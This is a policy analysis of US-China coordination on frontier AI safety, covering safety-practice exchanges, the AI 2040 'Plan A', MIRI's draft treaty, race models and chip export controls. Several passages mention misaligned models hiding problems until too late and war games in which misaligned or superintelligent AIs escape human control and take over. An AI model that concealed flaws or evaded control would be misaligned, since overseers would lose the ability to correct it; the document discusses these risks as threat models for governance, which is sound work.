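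Another approach changes the text used in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added artificial text to the training data to encourage good behaviour, and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper treats that effect as a loss to reduce, which developers call a "safety tax". Neither experiment suggests that these methods make models much more powerful.

The tests cover a narrow range of abilities, though. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI systems to find fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and measured side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. It did not test whether the fixes still worked after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A method could leave all three scores unchanged and still affect a model's performance on long software projects, where much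 of the commercial and military value lies.

Progress on safety is also hard to measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more capable, which lets developers present capability gains as progress on safety. So a method that appears to improve both may have improved only capability.

The best argument for the objection is that people can do more with a safer model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that poor alignment may hold back AI development, because developers can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If a better monitor let a Chinese company leave its research agents working overnight without supervision, the company's research could speed up even if benchmark scores stayed the same. None of these experiments measured this effect on the pace of research.

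### A test that could settle it

American researchers could study much of this without an agreement, because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. They could take a model such as Kimi K3, give the safety training to some copies but not others, and then put all the copies through the same reinforcement learning. They would compare how often attackers succeed, how well the copies do on long tasks, and how much work supervisors are willing to delegate to them.

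The experiment would need multiple runs both with and without the method. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese models closed about 6 percentage points of the gap in five months, or 1.2 points a month. At roughly that rate, a method that added one point would equal almost a month of catching up. If scores vary by about one point between identical runs, eight runs with the method and eight without would give a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. Ruling out a half-point gain would take about 31 runs of each kind.

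If the method sharply reduced successful attacks, added less than a point to capability and did not lead supervisors to give the model much more work, the objection to sharing it would be much weaker. If it added several points, or users responded by trusting the model with far more dangerous work, RAND's advice to stay with nontechnical subjects would look right. The results could well differ between a method for refusing biological questions and one for controlling research agents.

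For the exchange to improve safety, Chinese developers would also have to use the practices they receive. American testers could check this in the next open-weight release. If a later DeepSeek model still complied with nine in ten malicious requests in CAISI's test, the exchange would have done little for safety, and even a small leak could outweigh the benefit.

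## The case for joint rules on all frontier training

An exchange of safety practices leaves every developer free to ignore what it learns. A much more ambitious proposal would put all frontier training in both countries under rules that each government enforces at home and the other can check. The most detailed version is Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040.

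### Why an exchange might be too weak

A country that slows down alone can delay only for as long as its lead lasts before its rival catches up. Kokotajlo told the legal affairs publication Lawfare in August that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Washington could therefore order a three-month delay to make a new model safe and stay ahead, but if the work took two years, China would overtake long before it was finished, even if the two countries had shared information about testing. Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year, because developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. A misaligned model might also hide the problem until it is too late to fix.

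Some safeguards could slow a company's training too much for it to adopt them alone. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July, Kokotajlo gives the example of an alignment method that works very well but needs ten times as much compute. The 90-day run on 50,000 chips would take 900 days with this method, and a rival with the same cluster could complete ten ordinary runs in that time. Both developers would learn about the method through an exchange, but neither could be the first to use it without falling behind.

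Companies also control what they reveal in a voluntary exchange. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, describes how the group examined risks at four American companies. METR's staff had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. These companies had agreed to help an evaluator from their own country, and a Chinese evaluator would probably learn much less.

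This case depends heavily on how long safety work takes. If a few weeks of extra testing are enough, an exchange combined with a short common delay might provide most of the benefit with far fewer drawbacks. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing American progress would slow them too. If he is right, Washington can do more alone than one would expect from the six-month lead, though it would still need China's cooperation for a delay of several years.

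### The parts of Plan A

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator. American officials could see what Chinese regulators allowed DeepSeek to do, and Chinese officials could see the same for OpenAI. To make this possible, the two governments would track nearly all advanced chips and send auditors to each other's research data centres. Other countries with large AI programmes or chip industries would join later.

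The most radical part is "total research transparency", which would require companies to publish nearly all the work done in the data centres where they train models and run experiments, including code, model designs and safety techniques. They would keep the model weights and much of the training data secret. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, publication would let outside scientists check a company's safety case. It would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can read about immediately.

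Publication and slower progress would together let other companies catch up. Plan A treats this as a benefit because its goal is for several developers in several countries to have models of similar ability. No company or president could then control the only powerful AI, and a government that expects to keep up has less reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

Plan A includes two pauses. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while the two countries declare their chips and install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. The second pause begins in the mid-2030s, when models are about as good as top human experts in every field. Developers stop making the models more capable and use huge numbers of them for alignment research, inside data centres built to contain them. In the scenario this pause ends around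 2040, but Kokotajlo would let it continue if alignment were still unsolved.

The last part of Plan A is a way to undo the deal. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal ended, a new race would start with far more compute. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much compute would make AI research about 10 times as fast. A step that would have taken a year in 2029 might take five weeks. The plan would therefore let each country disable the other's new data centres, for example with chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's home territory.

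Destroying chips would restore only part of the earlier situation, because rivals would still know any published algorithms. Plan A is meant to limit this problem by slowing the search for better algorithms and getting most of its progress from additional compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, has suggested instead letting algorithms improve while restricting new data centres. If that deal broke down, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build the chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative.

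### The example run under Plan A

The developer of the 90-day run would train the model in its own building, on a campus where American and Chinese auditors work. The developer would not have to notify the other country separately, because the logs would record the run from the first day. Outside researchers could follow the training loss and read the code. They could also buy computing time on the campus to experiment on saved copies of the partly trained model, but they could not see or copy its weights.

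To protect the weights, the campus would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of it. At that speed, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights stored at one byte each, would take 32 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says it would take decades, but that would require a much slower connection or a far larger model. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from people noticing the theft in the published traffic, which could be difficult if the thief disguised the weights.

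The two countries would develop common safety practices by objecting to each other's methods. Suppose on day 58 Chinese researchers see that the American developer has begun training its model to reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, instead of in words. They could run their own tests on a saved copy of the model and publish the results. Beijing could then ask Washington to stop the practice, and Washington could demand that Chinese companies avoid it too. After several such disputes, developers in both countries would follow many of the same rules without anyone having written a complete procedure in advance.

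It is much less clear what happens if Washington refuses. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for offering little between shouting at the other side and destroying its data centres. Kokotajlo accepts that the process would be messy at first and hopes technical experts would gradually formalise it. The criticism is serious, because a threat to wreck both economies isn't credible in a dispute over one training method. If the two governments agreed on which test results halt a run and on the conditions for restarting it, they would have a smaller step to take. Plan A would work better alongside a common safety procedure than in place of one.

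### A stricter treaty and a lighter rule

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would stop frontier training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. The example run would use 160 times the main limit. People could keep using existing models.

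Under the treaty, owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in the example. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 operations, so smaller clusters pose little danger with today's methods. Better methods could change this, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and research that makes cheating harder to detect, such as work on training a large model across many scattered computers.

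The treaty would therefore forbid some of the research that Plan A would publish. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post defended the stricter approach because open research will probably lead someone to an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice depends mainly on whether dangerous AI will continue to need giant data centres. If it won't, publishing better algorithms could be disastrous.

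Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten started with the United States and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A, and those went better on average. But in one of them, the players limited compute without checking what companies used it for, and they made little progress on alignment. A new government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this happened about twice. This is weak evidence, because there were few games and the plan's own supporters ran them. The games still illustrate a danger of any long ban, including MIRI's: it may end before anyone has learned how to train safely.

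A rule could also bind both countries without stopping frontier training or publishing research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took proposals on AI to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei has separately proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. That would be a lighter joint rule if both governments adopted it.

| | Joint waiting period | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
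|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Continue | Continue after a first pause, under a shared capability limit | Stop above 10^24 operations |
| Research methods | Stay private | Become public | Some research becomes illegal |
| What each side must check | When training ended and how the company uses the model | Nearly all activity in research data centres | Chips, how owners use them, and banned research |
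| When the restriction ends | After 60 to 90 days for each model | When developers have solved alignment, around 2040 in the scenario | When development can continue without catastrophic risk |

The waiting period would help when a developer will wait only if its rival does. But 90 days is too short for the kind of safety work Kokotajlo describes, and it wouldn't make a tenfold increase in training costs affordable.

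### Giving away the American lead

Planned Obsolescence supports total research transparency, but says it would almost wipe out the value of the companies' secret methods and make the United States give up much of its lead over China. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak. It also describes two weaker options. In the first, "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a secure area, American and Chinese auditors watch them, and only reports approved by both sides come out. About 47% would still leak, mostly through what researchers remember when they go home. In the second, the researchers and auditors stay inside, which would cut the figure to about 14%. The plan calls these figures very rough guesses and says its writers are not security experts.

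Kokotajlo replies that China already gets many American ideas through copying, distillation and, he assumes, spying, and that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* adds that the deal could also work with a weaker, filtered form of transparency. This last reply is the most useful because, on the project's own figures, filtering would prevent about 20 percentage points of the leakage and still let both governments check the rules. But the public could not examine the safety cases, and companies would again have secrets worth racing for.

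### Government power over research

Séb Krier, a former British government official, objected that Plan A amounts to central planning and the de facto nationalisation of AI companies. The project answered that the companies would stay private and that the US government can already take control of a company's output or block its models. Publishing the research would let courts and voters see whether officials used these powers fairly.

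Readers pointed out that a government that uses those powers today loses political support and may lose in court. A treaty that makes the powers routine would remove some of that restraint. The project accepts that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a disadvantage if they misuse it. In one of its war games, developers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Transparency would make such a plot harder to hide, but people would also need a way to stop it. Kokotajlo suggests letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee check the president's decisions about AI, though he has not worked out the details.

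### A pause without a clear end

The first pause ends when the monitoring equipment is ready, which is easy to check. The second ends when developers have solved alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take or what would prove they had done it. Each government could also have selfish reasons to say that the work was finished or needed more time.

Astral Codex Ten replies that practical limits would keep the pause from lasting forever. Arms control treaties tend to break down, as New START did when Russia and the United States let it expire in 2026. A secret project using the small share of chips that inspectors missed might reach superintelligence after a decade or more. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training could eventually fit on hardware too small to find.

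These are good reasons to finish within a decade or two, but developers may not be able to. If alignment takes 30 years, the two countries must either continue a pause that is getting harder to enforce or build systems they don't know how to control. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail through a related mistake, in which regulators approve a dangerous AI because they believe it is safe. He worries most about the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

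### Whether China would see containment

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would reject the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China, which give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Without those concessions, Friedman says, the deal would preserve a decisive American lead, and Beijing would see it as containment.

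The project replies that China is losing the race and should prefer an enforced tie. The destruction mechanism would also let each country disable the other's data centres. Yet Kokotajlo says Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds as AI becomes more powerful and the American advantage in compute persists.

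That is possible, but the project's promise to Americans that they will keep more chips undercuts its promise to China that it will catch up in algorithms. Since most progress under Plan A comes from added compute, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the tie would not last. They would probably want a limit on each country's total compute, which would remove the American chip advantage that makes the deal easier to defend in Washington.

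### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that openness can make a race more dangerous, contrary to Plan A's assumption that it makes a race safer. In the paper's mathematical model, each developer has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking care slows a developer down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

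A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*. The follower can overtake by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when:

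*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *Δ*/*e*

The leader stays in front by choosing a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.6 and a gap *Δ* of 0.3, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

Solving the model for two developers with *e* = 0.6 gives these average chances of disaster:

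| What the developers know | *μ* = 0.6: cutting safety matters most | *μ* = 2: skill matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 75% | 21% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, since developers who don't know that the race is close have less reason to take risks. But real companies know a lot about their own AI systems, so the last two rows are the ones to compare. Learning about the rival raises the danger from 21% to 27% when skill matters most, and lowers it from 75% to 67% when cutting safety matters most. The model is a good reason to be careful about publishing progress during an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that secrecy is always safer.

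A binding deal changes the assumptions behind these results. In the model, each developer chooses its own level of safety and can't see the rival's choice. If both governments enforced a level of 0.95, the chance of disaster would be 5% whatever the developers knew about each other. Plan A would reveal safety measures as well as capabilities, and a shared capability limit would remove most of the prize for finishing first.

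If the deal collapses, the old assumptions apply again. By then, years of published research would have narrowed the gap between the two countries, and destroying the new data centres would not widen it. In the example, shrinking the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 would make the new race much more dangerous than the old one. Kokotajlo expects better alignment science, which the model leaves out, to make up for at least some of this. Filtered transparency would reduce the problem because it would reveal fewer algorithms while the deal lasted.

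Knowing whether a rival has stopped has a more encouraging effect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a newer model of two firms whose research can cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both always stop eventually. But each prefers to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, because the rival might be the kind that never does. Two governments could avoid part of this delay by pausing on the same date, if each could quickly check that the other had paused.

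### The authors' own odds

Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face breach, according to Lawfare, while his estimate for an unrestrained race fell from 30% to 20%. He thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. If governments did adopt Plan A, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, his figures give roughly a 15% chance that the two countries adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

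Kokotajlo thinks that opinion could change quickly after a frightening incident. In many of the project's war games, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control.

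## The American case for keeping a lead and the Chinese case for equal terms

Under Plan A, the United States would let China catch up in AI, on the theory that neither country is safe while one of them might win. Most American officials and companies believe Americans are safer with China behind. Chinese officials say a safety rule is legitimate only if it leaves their companies free to close the gap. The dispute affects even modest rules, because a test that delays a training run can change who is ahead.

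### Why Americans want to stay ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Anthropic writes that authoritarian governments have always needed many people for surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could do this work instead. The country with the best models would also get new military abilities first. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April. The model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

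The paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that Washington could extend this lead to 12–24 months by 2028 if it stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models and from using American chips that are smuggled or housed in foreign data centres. It cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

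Anthropic also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies in both countries would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but expects them to achieve most when the United States has a large advantage. It adds that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

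Anthropic would gain commercially if Washington held back its Chinese competitors, so the argument needs checking. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Mythos is a good answer to the first question for cyberattacks, where a model can do damage without factories, but a weaker one for military power in general.

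### Rejecting rules or negotiating from strength

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly declared that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that he says stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned again in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) supports Trump's instinct. On this view, even a rule that binds both countries equally would disadvantage the leading country, because it has more to lose from a delay.

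In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis of the May summit for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) is wary of deals with China in general and expects the rivalry to continue whatever the leaders sign. Harding argues that the United States should presume that Chinese trade and investment proposals are unacceptable unless they pose no security risk or one that it can fully mitigate, and lists AI among the sensitive sectors. The analysis doesn't discuss rules for AI training. Officials who applied the same presumption to such rules could probably still accept an incident channel, but little that involved sharing technical knowledge.

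Bessent is willing to go a little further. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". His approach allows agreements on particular dangers as long as they don't slow American companies.

Other supporters of a lead want common rules and think the United States will get better ones if it negotiates from strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian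 ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

The same essay urges Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These restrictions fit with the essay's call for a slowdown, since American companies can slow down for longer if China is also moving slowly. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly supports both American leadership and guidelines that the two governments would write together.

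These two groups often support the same export controls but disagree about what a lead is for. Trump treats the lead as the goal, while Amodei would give up part of it for safety.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

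According to the advisory, the companies went through resellers that hid the requests' origin, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The Chinese foreign ministry replied the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China's AI development was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and cooperate, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

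The general accusation is believable. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar ones, and Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that described distillation as a "back door" that the country's developers depend on. The advisory is less reliable on details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence with few conditions.

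The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to hidden access, broken terms of use and the scale of the copying, so the two governments could in principle agree on which uses are acceptable. But the advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which could cause trouble for safety talks. A Chinese institute testing an American model through an ordinary account might receive altered answers and draw the wrong conclusion about the model's safety. Joint testing would need accounts that both sides had agreed on.

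### The November rule on rented chips

American export law long covered the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic's May paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January to extend the law to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

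The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day they met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

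China's usual reply is that American export controls constrain its companies, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported from the September summit. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. It had suspended some of its controls on these exports only until November 2026, according to DigiChina. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society warned that every new control invites retaliation. Ng reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

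### What China means by equal terms

Chinese officials set out their position well before the present talks. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, supports discussion of an international institution within the United Nations, and calls for sharing AI under open-source terms. The same document says that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase Xi repeated in Washington and Shenzhen in 2026.

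The Chinese case starts from the idea that countries should help write the rules they have to follow. If Washington first denies China chips and then proposes limits on training, Chinese officials interpret the proposal as a request to accept second place permanently. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported.

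Many Chinese also regard American control of the best AI as a danger in itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes for DigiChina that after Mythos came out, Beijing worried that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Anthropic has the same fear about a Chinese Mythos. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expressed a more personal version in a blog post that spread widely in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post, in which Liu argues that everyone should have cheap, open access to the best AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

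Three demands follow from this position.

Cai Cuihong warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent, aisafetychina reports. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives some support to this suspicion. It describes how American concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a focus on China, followed by sweeping export controls in October 2022.

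Cai wants the United Nations to have a role in governing AI and insists on including developing countries, so that a few technological powers don't govern it alone. This position gives China allies, since most countries have no frontier AI developer and would otherwise have no vote.

**Protection for open-weight models.** Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has called for cooperation on catastrophic risks, most recently at the Munich Security Conference in February. At a discussion in Paris a year earlier, she argued that open-source development was the best way to prevent harm because more people could find and fix problems. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could also misuse open models, but acknowledged that outsiders could examine DeepSeek's model more easily than ChatGPT.

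Beijing is vague about what it would accept in return. In public statements it endorses human control and cooperation but rarely names a test result that should stop a training run. A country that is behind also has a reason to dismiss any inconvenient test as containment. If Washington proposed a biological weapons test that applied equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Beijing still refused, a wish for equality would hardly explain the refusal.

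### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has begun building an institution to go with these demands. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China launched it in July 2026. Its tasks in the original proposal were cooperation on innovation, help for countries that are behind, and coordination of rules.

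Such a body could teach officials in many countries how to test models and give them a say over technology that affects them. It is less suited to setting pass marks for training runs that take place almost entirely in two countries. The United States is also unlikely to accept its rules, given Kratsios's objection to global governance.

Chinese experts don't fully agree on how much say other countries should have. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations writes that only China and the United States can lead other countries to an effective framework, which is close to the club that Cai opposes. For nuclear weapons, Sun has suggested that the two countries build on their agreement on human control, then extend it to other nuclear powers and take it to the UN. A similar sequence might work for training runs. Washington and Beijing could negotiate the tests first and let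 other countries join later, though those countries might object to rules they had no part in writing.

### Shared words with different meanings

Both governments could sign a statement that frontier models must be "secure and controllable" and expect different things from it. The Chinese phrase is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), and *anquan* means both safety and security. Since the mid-2010s, Chinese laws and procurement rules have used the phrase for technology that foreigners can't cut off or spy through. With AI, it can also mean that people can stop the system, or that its answers stay within the limits the state sets.

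An American engineer would probably think first of thieves copying the weights and of a model that resists its operators, so an American negotiator could cite the statement to demand locked weights. A Chinese negotiator could cite the same statement to justify replacing American chips with domestic ones.

| Word | Usual American emphasis | Usual Chinese emphasis | A more precise wording |
|---|---|---|---|
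| Secure | Nobody can steal the weights | No foreign supplier can cut off the system or spy through it | No one person can copy the weights alone |
| Controllable | People can stop a model that misbehaves | People can stop it, and the state can control its supply and content | Staff can halt the model within an agreed number of seconds |
| Reciprocity | The deal advances American interests as well as Chinese ones | Neither country writes the rules alone | Both hand over the same test results on the same day |

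"Strategic stability", the phrase both presidents endorsed in May, has the same problem. Harding points out that the White House made it conditional on fairness and reciprocity, while China expects each side to respect the other's "core interests". China could describe American arms sales to Taiwan as a breach of that understanding. A safety procedure with its own precise definitions would be less open to such disputes.

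### Does a lead buy time for safety?

A lead can in principle give safety researchers time. In the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading developer takes more precautions when it is further ahead. How much time the United States could gain depends on what happens to Chinese progress when American progress stops. The table shows how long American developers could pause before China caught up. The lead is defined here as the time China would need, at its current speed, to reach the current American level.

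| American lead | If China keeps its full speed | If China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If the United States had a six-month lead and China kept going at full speed, even the shorter of Amodei's two delays would put the United States behind. An 18-month lead would allow a one-year delay with six months to spare. On these figures, Anthropic's plan for a longer lead would give the United States useful time.

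The distillation advisory gives a reason to think China would slow down. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. If they are right, Chinese developers would struggle without new American models to copy. On the day the advisory came out, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." His statement undermines Trump's claim that regulation could let China overtake the United States. If China depends heavily on copying, American companies can be more cautious than Trump suggests. The dependence probably has limits, since Chinese developers could still learn from models already on the market and improve their own methods.

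A lead does not guarantee that American companies would use the time for safety. They used some of it that way in 2026. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 12 days. But these delays are far shorter than a year, and the companies have so far used most of their advantage to move faster. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

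A national lead also does little to reduce competition among American companies. Anthropic could be two years ahead of DeepSeek and still fear losing customers to OpenAI next month. The second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries, addresses this problem, but Trump's version of the argument has no such step. A longer lead over China would probably help safety only if American companies also had to follow a common rule at home.

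Anthropic's paper says that competition with China has no finish line, which raises a further difficulty. If Washington's lead always has to grow, Washington can never safely give any of it up.

### Do chip controls make China more willing?

The best evidence that export controls give Washington leverage comes from Chinese executives. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who called limited chips and computing resources the "most severe problem" in May 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on chips rather than money. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could help China close the gap. Feith (2026), also testifying to the Senate, presented export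 controls as a way to preserve American advantages. Controls only partly explain the shortage, since Chinese developers, especially start-ups, also have less money, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

But the Chinese government doesn't always want what Chinese companies want. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, and Beijing slowed purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology, according to Lee. Bessent said in November that companies had still placed few orders. A government that discourages its companies from buying available chips is unlikely to make large concessions on safety to get more of them.

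Export controls also give Washington leverage only if China can do something to have them lifted. Suppose China values a safety agreement at 10 and carrying on without one at 12, and the controls reduce either value by 5. If Washington keeps the controls in either case, it may preserve the American lead, but China gets 5 by agreeing and 7 by refusing, so it refuses. If Washington lifts them in return for agreement, China does better to agree, getting 10 instead of 7. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which he restated in November as coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei).

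In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) instead proposes using the threat of throttling trade to bargain for a mutual deal. Salib thinks China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Rented computing power would suit this bargain better than chip sales, because Washington could withdraw a data centre's licence if China broke the deal, whereas chips already in China would stay there. The November rule relies on licences, so the United States could make such an offer, but supporters of keeping a US lead would object that every licence helps a Chinese developer train a better model.

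Hostile measures have not stopped the two governments from talking. The distillation advisory came out 12 days before the New York meeting, and the chip rule came out three days before the one in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that Amodei's language made Chinese participation unrealistic, citing a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperation. The study examined the public, not leaders, and Chinese officials joined the talks anyway. But the talks have required very little of either country, so we can't infer from them how controls would affect a binding procedure.

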